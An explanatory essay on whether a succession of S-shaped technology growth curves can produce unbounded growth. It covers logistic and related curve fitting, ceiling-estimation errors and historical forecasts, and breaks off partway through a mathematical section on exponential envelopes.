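# Whether a chain of S-curves can produce unlimited technological growth

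## Growth curves with a ceiling, and the question they raise

An S-curve is a growth curve that starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off as it approaches a ceiling that it never passes. Forecasters use S-curves to describe epidemics, populations and the improvement of technologies. Progress on a new kind of device is often slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the device nears the limits of its materials or basic design. Engineers could make vacuum tubes very small, for instance, but not small enough to build a modern computer from them.

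Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 machines from the twentieth century. They used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, electrical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through each change of technology. A succession like this is a chain of S-curves. Each S-curve in the chain is a step, its gain is the amount it adds to the level, and the interval is the time between one step and the next. The envelope is the smooth overall curve that the steps trace.

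If every S-curve in a chain has a ceiling, does the whole chain have one too? Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one runs out, so exponential growth continues. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that the chain follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. They agree that growth in any single technology levels off, but disagree about whether growth across a long series of technologies does too. That question is partly empirical and partly mathematical.

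### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Thomas Malthus contrasted the two in 1798, and *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) turns his argument into a set of exercises. A population of 7 million doubles every 25 years, while farmers add enough food for another 7 million people over the same period. After a century there are 112 million people and food for 35 million.

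The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst found a real case of exponential growth in the early censuses of the United States. Between 1790 and 1840 the population rose from 3.9 million to 17.1 million, growing by a factor of about 2.1 every 25 years. Verhulst regarded this as an exception, possible only because the settlers had almost unlimited fertile land. Elsewhere the good land fills up and growth slows. Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, dates Verhulst's formula for growth under such a limit to 1838. The formula gives the logistic curve, the standard S-curve. Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920, apparently without knowing of Verhulst.

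The idea behind the logistic curve is that growth depends on two things at once: how much there is already, and how much room remains. As an equation:

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/K)

Here X is the level at time t, and dX/dt is the speed at which the level is rising. K is the ceiling. The bracket (1 − X/K) is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled, so it is close to 1 at the start and close to 0 at the end. The growth rate r is the rate that would apply if the ceiling were infinitely far away; r = 0.1 per year means growth of roughly 10% a year in the early stages. The solution is

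X(t) = K/(1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where exp is the exponential function and t0 is the date at which the level reaches half the ceiling. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at that moment.

Modis illustrates the curve using a ceiling of 100, a growth rate of 0.1 per year and a midpoint at year 50. The table compares it with the exponential curve it resembles early on.

| Year | Logistic curve | Matching exponential |
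|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 28 | 10 | 11 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 72 | 90 | 903 |
| 100 | 99.3 | 14,841 |

For the first 28 years the two columns are nearly the same. Modis estimates that most people would notice the difference once the exponential is 15% above the logistic curve, which happens when the logistic curve reaches about 13% of its ceiling. Before that, a good exponential fit is very weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

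In this example, the curve takes 44 years to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If p is the fraction of the ceiling reached, the solution rearranges to t − t0 = (1/r) ln(p/(1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.2, at p = 0.9 and about −2.2 at p = 0.1, so the climb takes about 4.4/r. This time doesn't depend on the ceiling K, so a curve with the same r and a ceiling of a billion also takes 44 years.

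Hyperbolic growth differs from the other three in that its level goes to infinity as a fixed future date, t*, approaches. The level is proportional to 1/(t* − t), or to a power of it, and the divisor shrinks towards zero as t nears t*. In the simplest version, with a level of 1 and 100 years to go, the level reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after another 25, and 8 after another 12.5. Each doubling here takes half as long as the one before, rather than equally long as under exponential growth, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 100 years.

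A single equation covers three of the four types. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses models in which a quantity's growth depends on its current level according to dX/dt = aX^φ, where a is a positive constant and the exponent φ measures the strength of the feedback. Growth is linear when φ = 0, because the level then has no effect on it, exponential when φ = 1, and hyperbolic when φ is above 1. The logistic curve also needs the factor that shrinks as X approaches its ceiling.

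### Logarithmic scales and the missing knee

Charts of technological progress usually have a logarithmic vertical scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. An exponential grows by the same factor every year, so it appears as a straight line. A linear trend gets flatter over time. A logistic curve starts out straight and then bends towards the horizontal at its ceiling, while a hyperbolic curve bends upward until it is vertical at t*.

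All this assumes an ordinary scale for time. Plotted this way, the points for Kurzweil's 49 machines curve upward, because the doubling time, which was three years until 1950, had shortened to about one year by the end of the century. That growth is faster than exponential, though not necessarily hyperbolic.

The logarithmic scale also clears up a confusion about the "knee" of an exponential curve. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, wrote that technology was starting to reach the knee, the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. Modis objects that exponentials have no knees, and he is right about the mathematics. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, an ordinary ten-year chart shows it staying near the bottom until about year seven and then rising steeply. On a twenty-year chart, the first ten years look completely flat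 and the steep rise starts around year seventeen. The position of the bend depends on the vertical scale, and a logarithmic chart has no bend at all.

The writer Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay from an online book in progress. An exponential on an ordinary chart looks almost vertical at whatever date the chart ends, so people in any century could have drawn one and concluded that the explosion was about to happen. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere but argued that some doublings matter more than others. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When it grew by the same factor from 10 million to 80 million, it affected the world far more. This seems a fair reply, but it defines the knee, the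 point where growth takes off, by the effects on society rather than the shape of the curve. Finding that point would take evidence about what people can do at each level of technology, which growth charts don't contain.

### Three outcomes for a chain

In the very long run, a chain of S-curves that only ever adds to the level can do one of three things.

A growth curve can stay bounded, meaning it never passes a certain finite level. It can grow without bound, eventually passing every finite level while remaining finite at every date. Or it can reach infinity at a finite date, which is called a finite-time singularity.

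None of these is about speed in the near future. A quantity that gains one unit per century is unbounded because it will eventually pass any number, while one that rises a trillionfold in thirty years and then stops is bounded. Someone can therefore expect enormous change this century and still accept a ceiling, and proving that a ceiling exists does not show that it is near.

The third outcome shares its name with the "technological singularity", the predicted period of radical technological change, and the two are easily confused. The word comes from mathematics, where it applies when a growth rate goes to infinity, as CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains. Kurzweil introduces it with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. But he also describes the coming singularity as a period of change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly,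 and states that growth rates will remain finite throughout. In his reply to Kelly, he compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, which outsiders cannot see past, and calls discussions of infinity irrelevant.

Sandberg lists nine meanings that writers have given to the term "technological singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Only one of the nine involves progress becoming infinite in finite time, and Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible. An argument against infinite growth therefore does not weaken most predictions of a singularity, and a forecast of radical change is no reason to believe in unlimited growth.

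Some models fitted to real data have finite-time singularities. Several researchers fitted human population growth to a hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite at a definite date. According to Sandberg, the fit looked good for a long time, but the actual population has departed from it since 1970. Meyer and Vallee, whose work Sandberg also reviews, argued that trends in power, speed and manufacturing had probably been hyperbolic, and that each was made up of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies. They expected the pattern to break before anything became infinite, either through gentle regulation or through a catastrophe. On this reading, the model must fail by the date t*, but the growth it describes before then can still be real.

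### A finite chain always has a ceiling

A chain with a fixed number of steps cannot produce unlimited growth if each step adds at most some finite gain. The level can never rise above the starting level plus the sum of the maximum gains, which is finite, however steep the steps are or how quickly they follow one another.

New technologies usually replace old ones instead of adding to them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes in computers. This does not affect the analysis, because the gain from each step is the amount by which the new technology raises the best available level.

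What makes the fact easy to miss is how good an imitation of exponential growth a finite chain can give. Here is an invented example. A technology starts at level 1, and ten logistic steps follow, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. Their midpoints lie ten years apart, the first of them at year 0. Each step has a growth rate of 0.5 per year, so by the 4.4/r rule it takes about nine years to climb from 10% to 90% of its gain. Adding up the curves gives these levels:

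| Year | Level of the whole chain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 24 |
| 60 | 97 |
| 80 | 387 |
| 100 | 1,021 |
| 200 | 1,024 |

From year 0 to year 80, the level doubles every decade and stays within about 5% of a perfect exponential. With the usual measurement errors, real data would look like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Then the steps run out, and the level comes within a few units of 1,024 by year 100 and stays there.

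Nobody could foresee this from eighty years of clean exponential data. An eleventh step with a gain of 1,024 would have barely begun by year 80, so the record would look practically the same whether the chain was about to end or had another thousand steps left. Past growth can show that replacements have arrived so far, but predicting whether they will keep arriving requires a further argument about physics, the cost of research or how inventions come about.

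Unbounded growth therefore requires an endless supply of steps. A very large but finite supply would still leave a ceiling, though it might be too far away to matter. Even an endless supply doesn't guarantee unbounded growth, because the steps may shrink too quickly. If the first step adds 1 unit, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on forever, the total gain never exceeds 2 units.

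## How forecasters fit growth curves and estimate ceilings

To estimate the ceiling of a single technology, a forecaster plots its past data, chooses a type of curve, and adjusts the curve to fit the points as closely as possible. With a logistic curve, the forecaster adjusts the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint. According to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extrapolating trends, forecasters use S-curves more than any other growth curve.

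The data points may measure performance, such as transistors per chip, a running total, such as all the oil a country has ever pumped, or a new product's share of its market. This choice can reverse the forecast. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted one curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. Both curves level off, but the first implies that revenue stays high indefinitely, while the second implies that it falls to zero, because the total stops growing. Modis recommends running totals for things that come and go, like a product, and raw figures for things that last, like the internet. He put Microsoft among the things that come and go, perhaps half finished in 2007, unless it changed enough to become a different "species". Its revenue has more than tripled since then, even after inflation. Cloud computing may be such a change,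 but in that case the forecast depended on a guess that no large new business would come along.

For the spread of new products, forecasters often use a relative of the logistic curve that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The Bass model describes the spread of a new product with the equation dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), where F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought, p measures how readily people buy on their own initiative, and q measures how readily they copy earlier buyers. With p = 0, this is the logistic equation. Sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch, which is about nine years if p = 0.01 and q = 0.4. To convert fractions into numbers of buyers, the forecaster also needs the ceiling, which is the total number of eventual buyers.

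### Market shares and the Fisher-Pry line

When one technology replaces another, the ceiling seems to come for free, because no product can have more than 100% of a market. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, built a forecasting method on this. If the new technology's share f follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, then

ln(f/(1 − f)) = r(t − t0)

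In the Fisher-Pry model, the logarithm of the new technology's share divided by the old one's rises in a straight line over time, with slope r. A new share of 1% gives a logarithm of −4.6, 10% gives −2.2 and 50% gives 0. If r is 0.1 per year, the new technology takes 24 years to get from 1% to 10% and another 22 to reach half the market. A forecaster can therefore draw a line through the first few points and extend it to estimate when the new technology will take over. Fisher and Pry reported that the model fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well.

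The method also works for quantities other than shares, provided the forecaster knows the ceiling K. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends plotting the level N divided by the remainder, K − N, on a logarithmic scale. That ratio grows exponentially throughout, so it plots as a straight line, whereas N/K starts out straight and then bends. A wrong K also bends the line for N/(K − N), but early on the bend is too slight to notice.

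A technology's market share cannot exceed 100%, but its actual ceiling may be well below that. In 1977 the physicist Cesare Marchetti applied the method to the world's energy supply and found that the shares of wood, coal, oil and gas had followed straight lines for about a century. Modis concluded that the first few data points determine an energy source's future. He later extended the data to 2017, and *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) reports that the description is no longer valid. Coal and gas had begun to depart from their lines in the mid-1960s, and coal never faded away as the model required. Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution can stop short of 100% if part of the market is locked to the old technology.

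### Different shapes, different ceilings

A logistic curve is symmetrical, so its ceiling is exactly twice the level at which growth is fastest. The Gompertz curve, named after a nineteenth-century actuary, has its midpoint earlier. Its formula is X(t) = K exp(−a exp(−bt)), where a and b are positive constants, and its growth obeys

dX/dt = bX ln(K/X)

The Gompertz curve replaces the unfilled fraction in the logistic equation, 1 − X/K, with ln(K/X), where X is the current level and K is the ceiling. Gompertz growth is fastest at about 37% of the ceiling, where ln(K/X) = 1, while logistic growth is fastest at 50%. If a technology's growth peaked at a level of 50, the logistic curve would imply a ceiling of 100 and the Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 136.

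Raymond Pearl's forecast of the American population shows how much the choice of curve can affect the estimated ceiling. He fitted a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910 and got a ceiling of 197 million. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) points out that Pearl's own parameters, put into a curve of another shape, give 317 million for 2020. The census that year counted 331 million. Pearl's ceiling was too low because the curve he chose was symmetric, not because his parameters were wrong.

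### Why early data contain so little about the ceiling

The matching exponential for a logistic curve is K exp(r(t − t0)), the curve it resembles at the start. Dividing one by the other gives

exponential / logistic = 1 + exp(r(t − t0))

The second term, d, is the fraction by which the exponential exceeds the logistic curve. The logistic curve is at d/(1 + d) of its ceiling. The exponential is 1% higher when the logistic curve has reached about 1% of its ceiling, and 100% higher at the midpoint. When the exponential is 15% higher, the formula gives Modis's figure of 13%.

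The gap between a logistic and an exponential is harder to see in practice, because the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the same data, and a slightly lower growth rate hides part of the logistic's bend. When Modis fitted both curves to cumulative American oil production, the exponential did about as well as the logistic until 1951, when production had reached around 20% of the logistic ceiling.

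Forecasters can rarely estimate a technology's ceiling from its early growth rate. If a technology starts out growing at 10% a year and now stands at level 1, the logistic equation gives a current growth rate of 9.9% with a ceiling of 100 and 9.99% with a ceiling of 1,000. Few records of technological progress are precise enough to show a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

That difficulty comes from noise, and better measurements would reduce it. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a worse one in *Sigmoids behaving badly* ("sigmoid" is another word for S-curve). They write the growth of a level X as dX/dt = rX·H(X), where H is a slowing term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. In the logistic equation, H falls from the beginning, so three perfect measurements would fix the whole curve. But H could also stay at 1 until X reaches half the ceiling,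 and then fall. Growth would be exactly exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before it would fit every ceiling from twice the current level upwards.

Growth might start to slow late for ordinary reasons. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, a less technical blog post on the argument, gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If the majority behave differently, sales to enthusiasts give no information about how many of the majority will buy. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Although the two epidemics had quite different settings, their case counts matched for 18 days and then moved far apart.

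Software can fit a curve to early data, but the estimated ceiling tends to be too low. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits put the midpoint close to the date of the forecast and the ceiling at around twice the current level. In one simulated epidemic, the estimated midpoint kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Modis also warns that every fitting program is biased towards low ceilings. He recommends making several fits, giving different weights to different points, and keeping the one with the highest ceiling.

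Information about how the process works helps more. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared forecasts of how many households would install solar panels. The Bass curve was off by 47% on average in the periods held back for testing, because adoption was still at an early stage. A model of households weighing costs and benefits over time was off by 16%. Where no such information exists, a forecaster can at least try several ceilings. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) projects the number of accelerators in the world to 2050 with four curves, each with a different ceiling.

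### How large the fitting error is

Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured the error in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. That means the true ceiling should fall within the range nine times in ten. (Modis later quoted the same result with 95% confidence.)

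Modis has since used their tables to attach errors to real forecasts. Here they are beside the simulation result:

| Data | Part of the curve covered | Error in the ceiling | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US oil from standard drilling | 85% | ±2.8% | 95% |
| World energy use | 70% | ±14% | 90% |
| Simulated curves | at least 50% | under 20% | 90% |
| US oil from fracking | 30% | ±30% | 95% |
| World population since year 0 | early part | up to ±75% | 90% |

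These errors are smaller than the previous section's warnings would suggest because they measure only how well a logistic fit recovers a ceiling when the process really is logistic. They don't include the chance that the slowing term has another form, or that a new technology changes the process. The second column is also less reliable than it looks, since the part of the curve covered is the current level divided by the fitted ceiling. If that ceiling is far too low, the forecaster will believe that the data cover most of the curve and will report a small error.

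The last row illustrates this with Modis's two fits to the world's population. Data for 1900 to 2009 gave a ceiling below 10 billion. Data for the last 2,000 years, in coarse steps that hid the recent slowdown, gave 1.75 trillion, to be reached around the year 2700. He regards such a distant forecast as closer to fiction than science, which seems right. But the two ceilings differ by a factor of more than 170, far more than an error of 75% can explain.

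### Does at most a 14-fold rise remain?

Modis uses the 13% calculation against predictions of explosive growth. He argues that when a trend still looks exponential and is just starting to have a serious effect on society, its ceiling is about 7 to 14 times the present level. He considers that rise too small to be alarming.

The factor of 7 is a minimum, and it holds only if the curve is logistic. In that case, if nobody can see a 15% gap between the data and exponential growth, the current level is below 13% of the ceiling. The ceiling is then at least 7.7 times the current level, but it could also be a million times. If growth instead doesn't slow until halfway to the ceiling, the absence of a visible gap shows only that the ceiling is at least twice the current level.

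To estimate the maximum, Modis makes a separate assumption that no growth process can have a serious impact before it reaches about 10% of its final size. He compares it to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat until it reaches about a tenth of its full height. He gives three examples. Cars had replaced horses by the early 1930s, when cumulative US oil production was at 7% of its fitted ceiling. The factor of 14 comes from this 7%. World population was at 8% of its ceiling when its explosive growth began. Transistor counts were at about 12.5% of theirs in 2012, assuming the industry had three more doublings left.

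I find it hard to see why the assumption would hold for technology.

A technology's effect on society depends on its present capabilities, which are the same whether its ceiling turns out to be ten times higher or ten thousand times higher. Transistor counts are a counterexample to Modis's argument. He notes that they had doubled every two years since the early 1970s, so a chip from 1992 had about a thousandth as many transistors as one from 2012. Personal computers had already changed office work by 1992, when transistor counts were around 0.1% of a level they later reached. His cases also depend on ceilings taken from fits or assumed in advance, and on his own judgement of when each serious effect began.

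Someone who knows nothing about a technology might fall back on a general rule, but the available rules give very different forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues mention that a forecaster with no idea of the ceiling's scale could reasonably guess twice the current level, though they have often seen real ceilings far above that. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, favors Lindy's Law, under which a process will on average last about as long again as it has lasted already. For a trend that has risen a thousandfold in twenty years, the first rule predicts one more doubling, while the second predicts another thousandfold rise if growth continues at the same rate. The rules differ because the first assumes ignorance about the ceiling's level and the second assumes ignorance about how long growth will last, and neither assumption contains any information about the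 technology.

### The record of single-curve forecasts

Several of Modis's own forecasts can now be checked. For example, he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population, with perhaps a decade of slow growth before another wave. The United States and the European Union hold about a tenth of the world's people, so even if all of them were online, a 33% ceiling elsewhere would have kept the world total at around 40%. By 2024, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated the total at more than two-thirds.

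Modis found that a logistic curve fitted past US output three times better than an exponential, and concluded that growth would slow progressively from 2013. The better fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic fit can never be worse. According to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, real growth averaged about 2.4% a year in the decade after 2013, against a little under 2% in the decade before. The financial crisis lowered the earlier average, but there is no sign of the predicted slowdown.

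Other forecasts have also set the ceiling too low. *Quis pendit ipsa pretia* (2011) fitted a logistic curve to Facebook's user numbers and predicted an imminent ceiling when the site had about 800 million users. It later passed 3 billion. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was at least ten times as high.

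The best-known series of forecasting errors concerns solar power. The post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares actual installations with successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Edition after edition showed yearly installations levelling off, but they kept rising. The agency presents its main scenarios as the results of existing policies rather than as forecasts, which excuses some of the errors but doesn't explain why the projections were repeatedly too low. The post finds a similar pattern in UN projections of falling birth rates and in a 2026 fit to AI capabilities.

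Some growth-curve forecasts have succeeded, although critics collect the failures. Modis fitted a curve to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when many forecasters expected disaster, and predicted a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths. The share did level off near there by 1995, before better drugs brought it down. The result is impressive, although officials later revised some of the original figures by as much as 80%. Modis also forecast the number of American Nobel laureates, and ten years later his figure was 18% too low. This was another underestimate, but it was within his stated margin of error.

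American oil production shows how a forecast can hold for decades and then fail. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US production would peak around 1970, which it did, and Modis found that it followed the expected bell shape closely until about 2008. Then fracking, which releases oil from shale by fracturing the rock, sent production back up. Using data up to 2018, Modis found that oil from standard drilling was still close to its old curve, and he fitted a separate logistic curve to fracking. He predicted that fracking would reach the midpoint of its curve in early 2021 and that total US production would fall to 2.9 billion barrels in 2025. Instead, production hit a record of about 4.8 billion barrels in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Hubbert's method worked for half a century on the oil that drillers of his day knew how to extract, but his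 production data gave no sign of the later growth from fracking.

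## When a chain of S-curves stays bounded and when it grows exponentially

Fracking added a second growth curve to American oil production after the first had run down. A forecaster who expects more curves to follow has to model how they succeed one another as well as each individual curve. *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting* (metodolog.ru, 2009) reports that writers on science and technology started doing this in the 1960s, when forecasters were already using single S-curves regularly.

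### Where the envelope came from

One of the best early examples was the particle accelerator, which speeds up subatomic particles so that physicists can study the nucleus. Holton (1962), in *Scientific Research and Scholarship*, reproduced a chart of the energies reached by successive types of accelerator. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's machine of the early 1930s gave protons about 1 million electronvolts (1 MeV), and improvements eventually took that line of machines to about 60 MeV. The cyclotron of 1932 used a different design and soon reached higher energies. Its energy then levelled off because particles gain mass as they approach the speed of light, which limits how much more energy a cyclotron running at a fixed frequency can add. The betatron of 1940 used another design and reached higher energies still.

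The chart plots energy on a logarithmic scale, and a straight line along the top of the curves marks roughly the highest energy available in each year. The line rises tenfold every five years, from 500 MeV in 1948 to 5,000 MeV in 1953. It is an envelope, although Holton called the process "escalation".

Progress was already falling behind the line when Holton published it. At a tenfold rise every five years, the top energy should have been about 125,000 MeV by 1960, but the new synchrotron at Brookhaven reached 33,000 MeV that year. Laslett (1964), in *Problems and advances in high‐energy accelerator design*, pointedly declined to show a chart of the kind that makes ever higher energies look inevitable.

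Laslett's caution was justified. If the line had continued, the top energy in 2022 would have been about 3 × 10^17 MeV. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator in the world, reached 6.8 million MeV that year. Because the collider smashes two beams together head on, it is equivalent to one beam of roughly 10^11 MeV hitting a stationary target, but that is still about three million times too low. New kinds of accelerator kept arriving after 1962, but they came too slowly, or added too little energy, to stay on the line.

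Envelopes that grow more slowly have lasted longer. Holton mentions that the accuracy of measuring time and the angles between stars doubled about every 20 years from 1600 to 1930, a total increase of around 90,000 times.

Forecasters used charts like these to plan ahead. In *A Plot In Time*, a letter about a 1990 article on accelerators, Brodd says such a chart helps identify when a new technology will develop so that progress can continue. This seems to overstate what the chart can do, since it can only give the date by which a replacement is needed.

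Holton's explanation of why replacements appear starts by comparing researchers to explorers in an ocean with a limited number of islands. News of the first discoveries attracts more ships, so discoveries speed up, then slow down as the undiscovered islands run out. He thought half the interesting ideas in a lively field of physics might be gone in five to fifteen years, three quarters in twice that time, and seven eighths in three times as long.

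Holton then called this picture "fatally incomplete", because an island may turn out to be a peninsula of a larger land mass. Wilhelm Röntgen seemed to have exhausted the main features of X-rays in 1895. In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues found that crystals diffract X-rays, which transformed the study of both. Discoveries therefore follow a series of curves, each branching from an earlier one. A later blog post, *When do ideas get easier to find*, concludes that new research organisations should invest in "branch-finding". Holton deliberately kept his model qualitative. Without numbers for the sizes of the curves and the times between them, it is compatible with almost any kind of growth.

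The historian of science Derek de Solla Price also wrote about escalation, in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*. As The New York Review of Books reported that year, Price found that science had doubled every ten to fifteen years for almost three centuries. Another century at that rate would require two scientists for every person in the country, so he concluded that growth had to level off. But he thought it might not level off smoothly. The curve could start swinging up and down, or conditions could change and a new S-curve could start from the ceiling of the old one, as happened when universities were founded at the end of the Middle Ages. According to Kaiser (2012), Price came to see S-curves everywhere, including in the number of known chemical elements and the energies of accelerators.

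In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price estimated that the passage from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling periods, whatever the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, that is the time between reaching 26% and 74% of the ceiling. He thought the slowdown had begun in about 1950 and expected virtual breakdown 30 to 45 years later, by 1995 at the latest. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, found that the output of scientific publications still appeared to be growing exponentially. Either the ceiling was higher than Price thought or a new curve had started, but we can't tell which from a count of publications.

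The economist Robert Ayres, who published a textbook on technology forecasting in 1969, defended what forecasters called the envelope curve method. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) wrote that the strongest argument for continued growth was inertia, meaning that the economy is more likely to continue its past trends than to depart from them. By then he doubted that exponential growth would last until 2100, partly because the largest gains in the efficiency of turning fuel into useful work had come before 1970.

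In *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO, Hetman lists the envelope curve among projection methods and warns that projection assumes past conditions will continue practically unchanged. For an envelope, the important conditions are the gain from each step and the interval between steps.

### Adding up completed steps

The simplest chain is a staircase, in which each technology delivers its whole gain at once. The level after n steps is the starting level plus the sum of the first n gains. The intervals between steps determine when the chain reaches that level.

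If the gains in a chain have a finite sum, as the halving gains described earlier do, the chain is bounded no matter how fast the steps arrive. A step every second instead of every decade would only bring the level close to its ceiling sooner. Holton's ocean is bounded in this way, because the explorers find half the islands, then another quarter, then another eighth. Sandberg considers the same possibility for knowledge as a whole. If the universe contains only a finite number of useful facts, knowledge could follow a logistic curve up to a ceiling, though other things of value might keep growing.

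If the steps continue indefinitely and their gains have an infinite sum, the level eventually passes every finite value. The table shows how fast the level grows when the interval between steps is constant.

| Gain from step n | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^n | 0.999 | 1.000 | Bounded |
| 1/n | 2.9 | 5.2 | Logarithmic |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | Linear |
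| n | 55 | 5,050 | Quadratic |
| 2^n | 2,046 | 2.5 × 10^30 | Exponential |

Exponential growth needs each gain to be a fixed multiple q of the one before, with q above 1. If the interval is T years, t years contain t/T steps, and the gains grow by a factor of q^(t/T) in that time. This is the same as exp(gt), where

g = ln q/T

is the growth rate of the envelope. For Holton's accelerators, with q = 10 and T = 5 years, g is 0.46 per year and the doubling time is 1.5 years. A hundredfold step every ten years would give the same growth rate, so an envelope alone doesn't reveal how large its steps are.

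When q, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is below 1, total growth is bounded at 1/(1 − q) times the first gain. It is hard to tell from a short record whether q is above or below 1. Suppose the first gain is 1. After 20 steps, the total is about 22 if each gain is 1% larger than the one before, and about 18 if each is 1% smaller. But the first total keeps growing exponentially, while the second never exceeds 100.

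Gains of 1/n add up to an unlimited total, but very slowly. The total passes 10 only at step 12,367, which would take more than 120,000 years at one step a decade, and it passes 20 after about 272 million steps. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, analyses sequences of this kind and finds that even gains of 1/(n ln n), which shrink slightly faster, still add up to infinity.

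Gains of 1/n add up to a total that grows without limit, but the total for gains of 1/n^1.01 never exceeds about 101. After a thousand steps the totals are 7.49 and 7.25, so nobody could tell from any realistic record which chain has a ceiling. In practice this hardly matters, because both are growing extremely slowly by then.

The intervals matter as much as the gains. Suppose every step adds 1 unit, as in the linear row of the table, but the first interval is 10 years, the second 5, the third 3.3, and the nth 10/n. The time to complete n steps is

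10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n) ≈ 10 × (ln n + 0.58)

so n, which is also the total gain, is about 0.56 × exp(t/10). The chain now grows exponentially and doubles every 6.9 years, although no technology in it adds more than the first one did. These intervals have an infinite sum, so the level is finite at every date. Intervals with a finite sum would fit infinitely many steps in before a fixed date, which is how a chain could reach a finite-time singularity.

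### Smooth curves and the ripple

Real technologies take time to mature, and the next one often starts before the last has finished. To allow for this, replace each stair with a full logistic curve. Let curve n have a gain of q^n and reach its midpoint at time nT. The mathematics is easiest if the chain has no first or last curve, so that n runs through all the whole numbers, negative as well as positive. The level is the sum

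f(t) = Σ q^n / (1 + exp(−r(t − nT)))

where Σ means adding the terms for every n, and r is the growth rate of each single curve.

After T years, every curve has reached the stage of development that the curve before it had reached at the start, and its gain is q times as large. The whole sum is therefore q times as large:

f(t + T) = q f(t)

We can check this by replacing t with t + T in the formula, which changes the inner bracket to t − (n − 1)T. If we write m for n − 1, q^n becomes q × q^m, and factoring out q leaves the original sum.

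Now divide the level by the exponential exp(gt), with g = ln q/T as before, and call the result p(t). Over T years the level and the exponential both grow by a factor of q, so p(t) comes back to the same value. This gives

f(t) = exp(gt) p(t), with p(t + T) = p(t)

The level is an exponential multiplied by a factor that repeats with every step. The argument also works for S-curves other than the logistic, such as the Gompertz, as long as all the curves have the same shape and differ only in size and date. It still works if f(t) is the level of the best single technology at each date instead of the sum, which suits cases where new devices completely replace old ones.

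In a chain with tenfold gains every ten years and r = 1 per year, curve 0 is at its midpoint at year 0 and contributes 0.5. The earlier curves are practically complete and contribute 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on, which adds up to 0.11. The next curve, which will eventually add 10, has so far added only 0.0005, so the level is about 0.61. By year 5, curve 0 is almost complete at 0.99, the earlier curves still contribute 0.11, and the next has reached 0.07, for a total of 1.17. At year 10 the level is 6.1, exactly ten times the level at year 0.

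The growth rate g is ln 10/10, or 0.23 per year, so the trend doubles every three years. This table compares the level with the trend 0.475 × 10^(t/10), which runs through the middle of the ripple.

| Year | Level | Trend | Level divided by trend |
|---|---|---|---|
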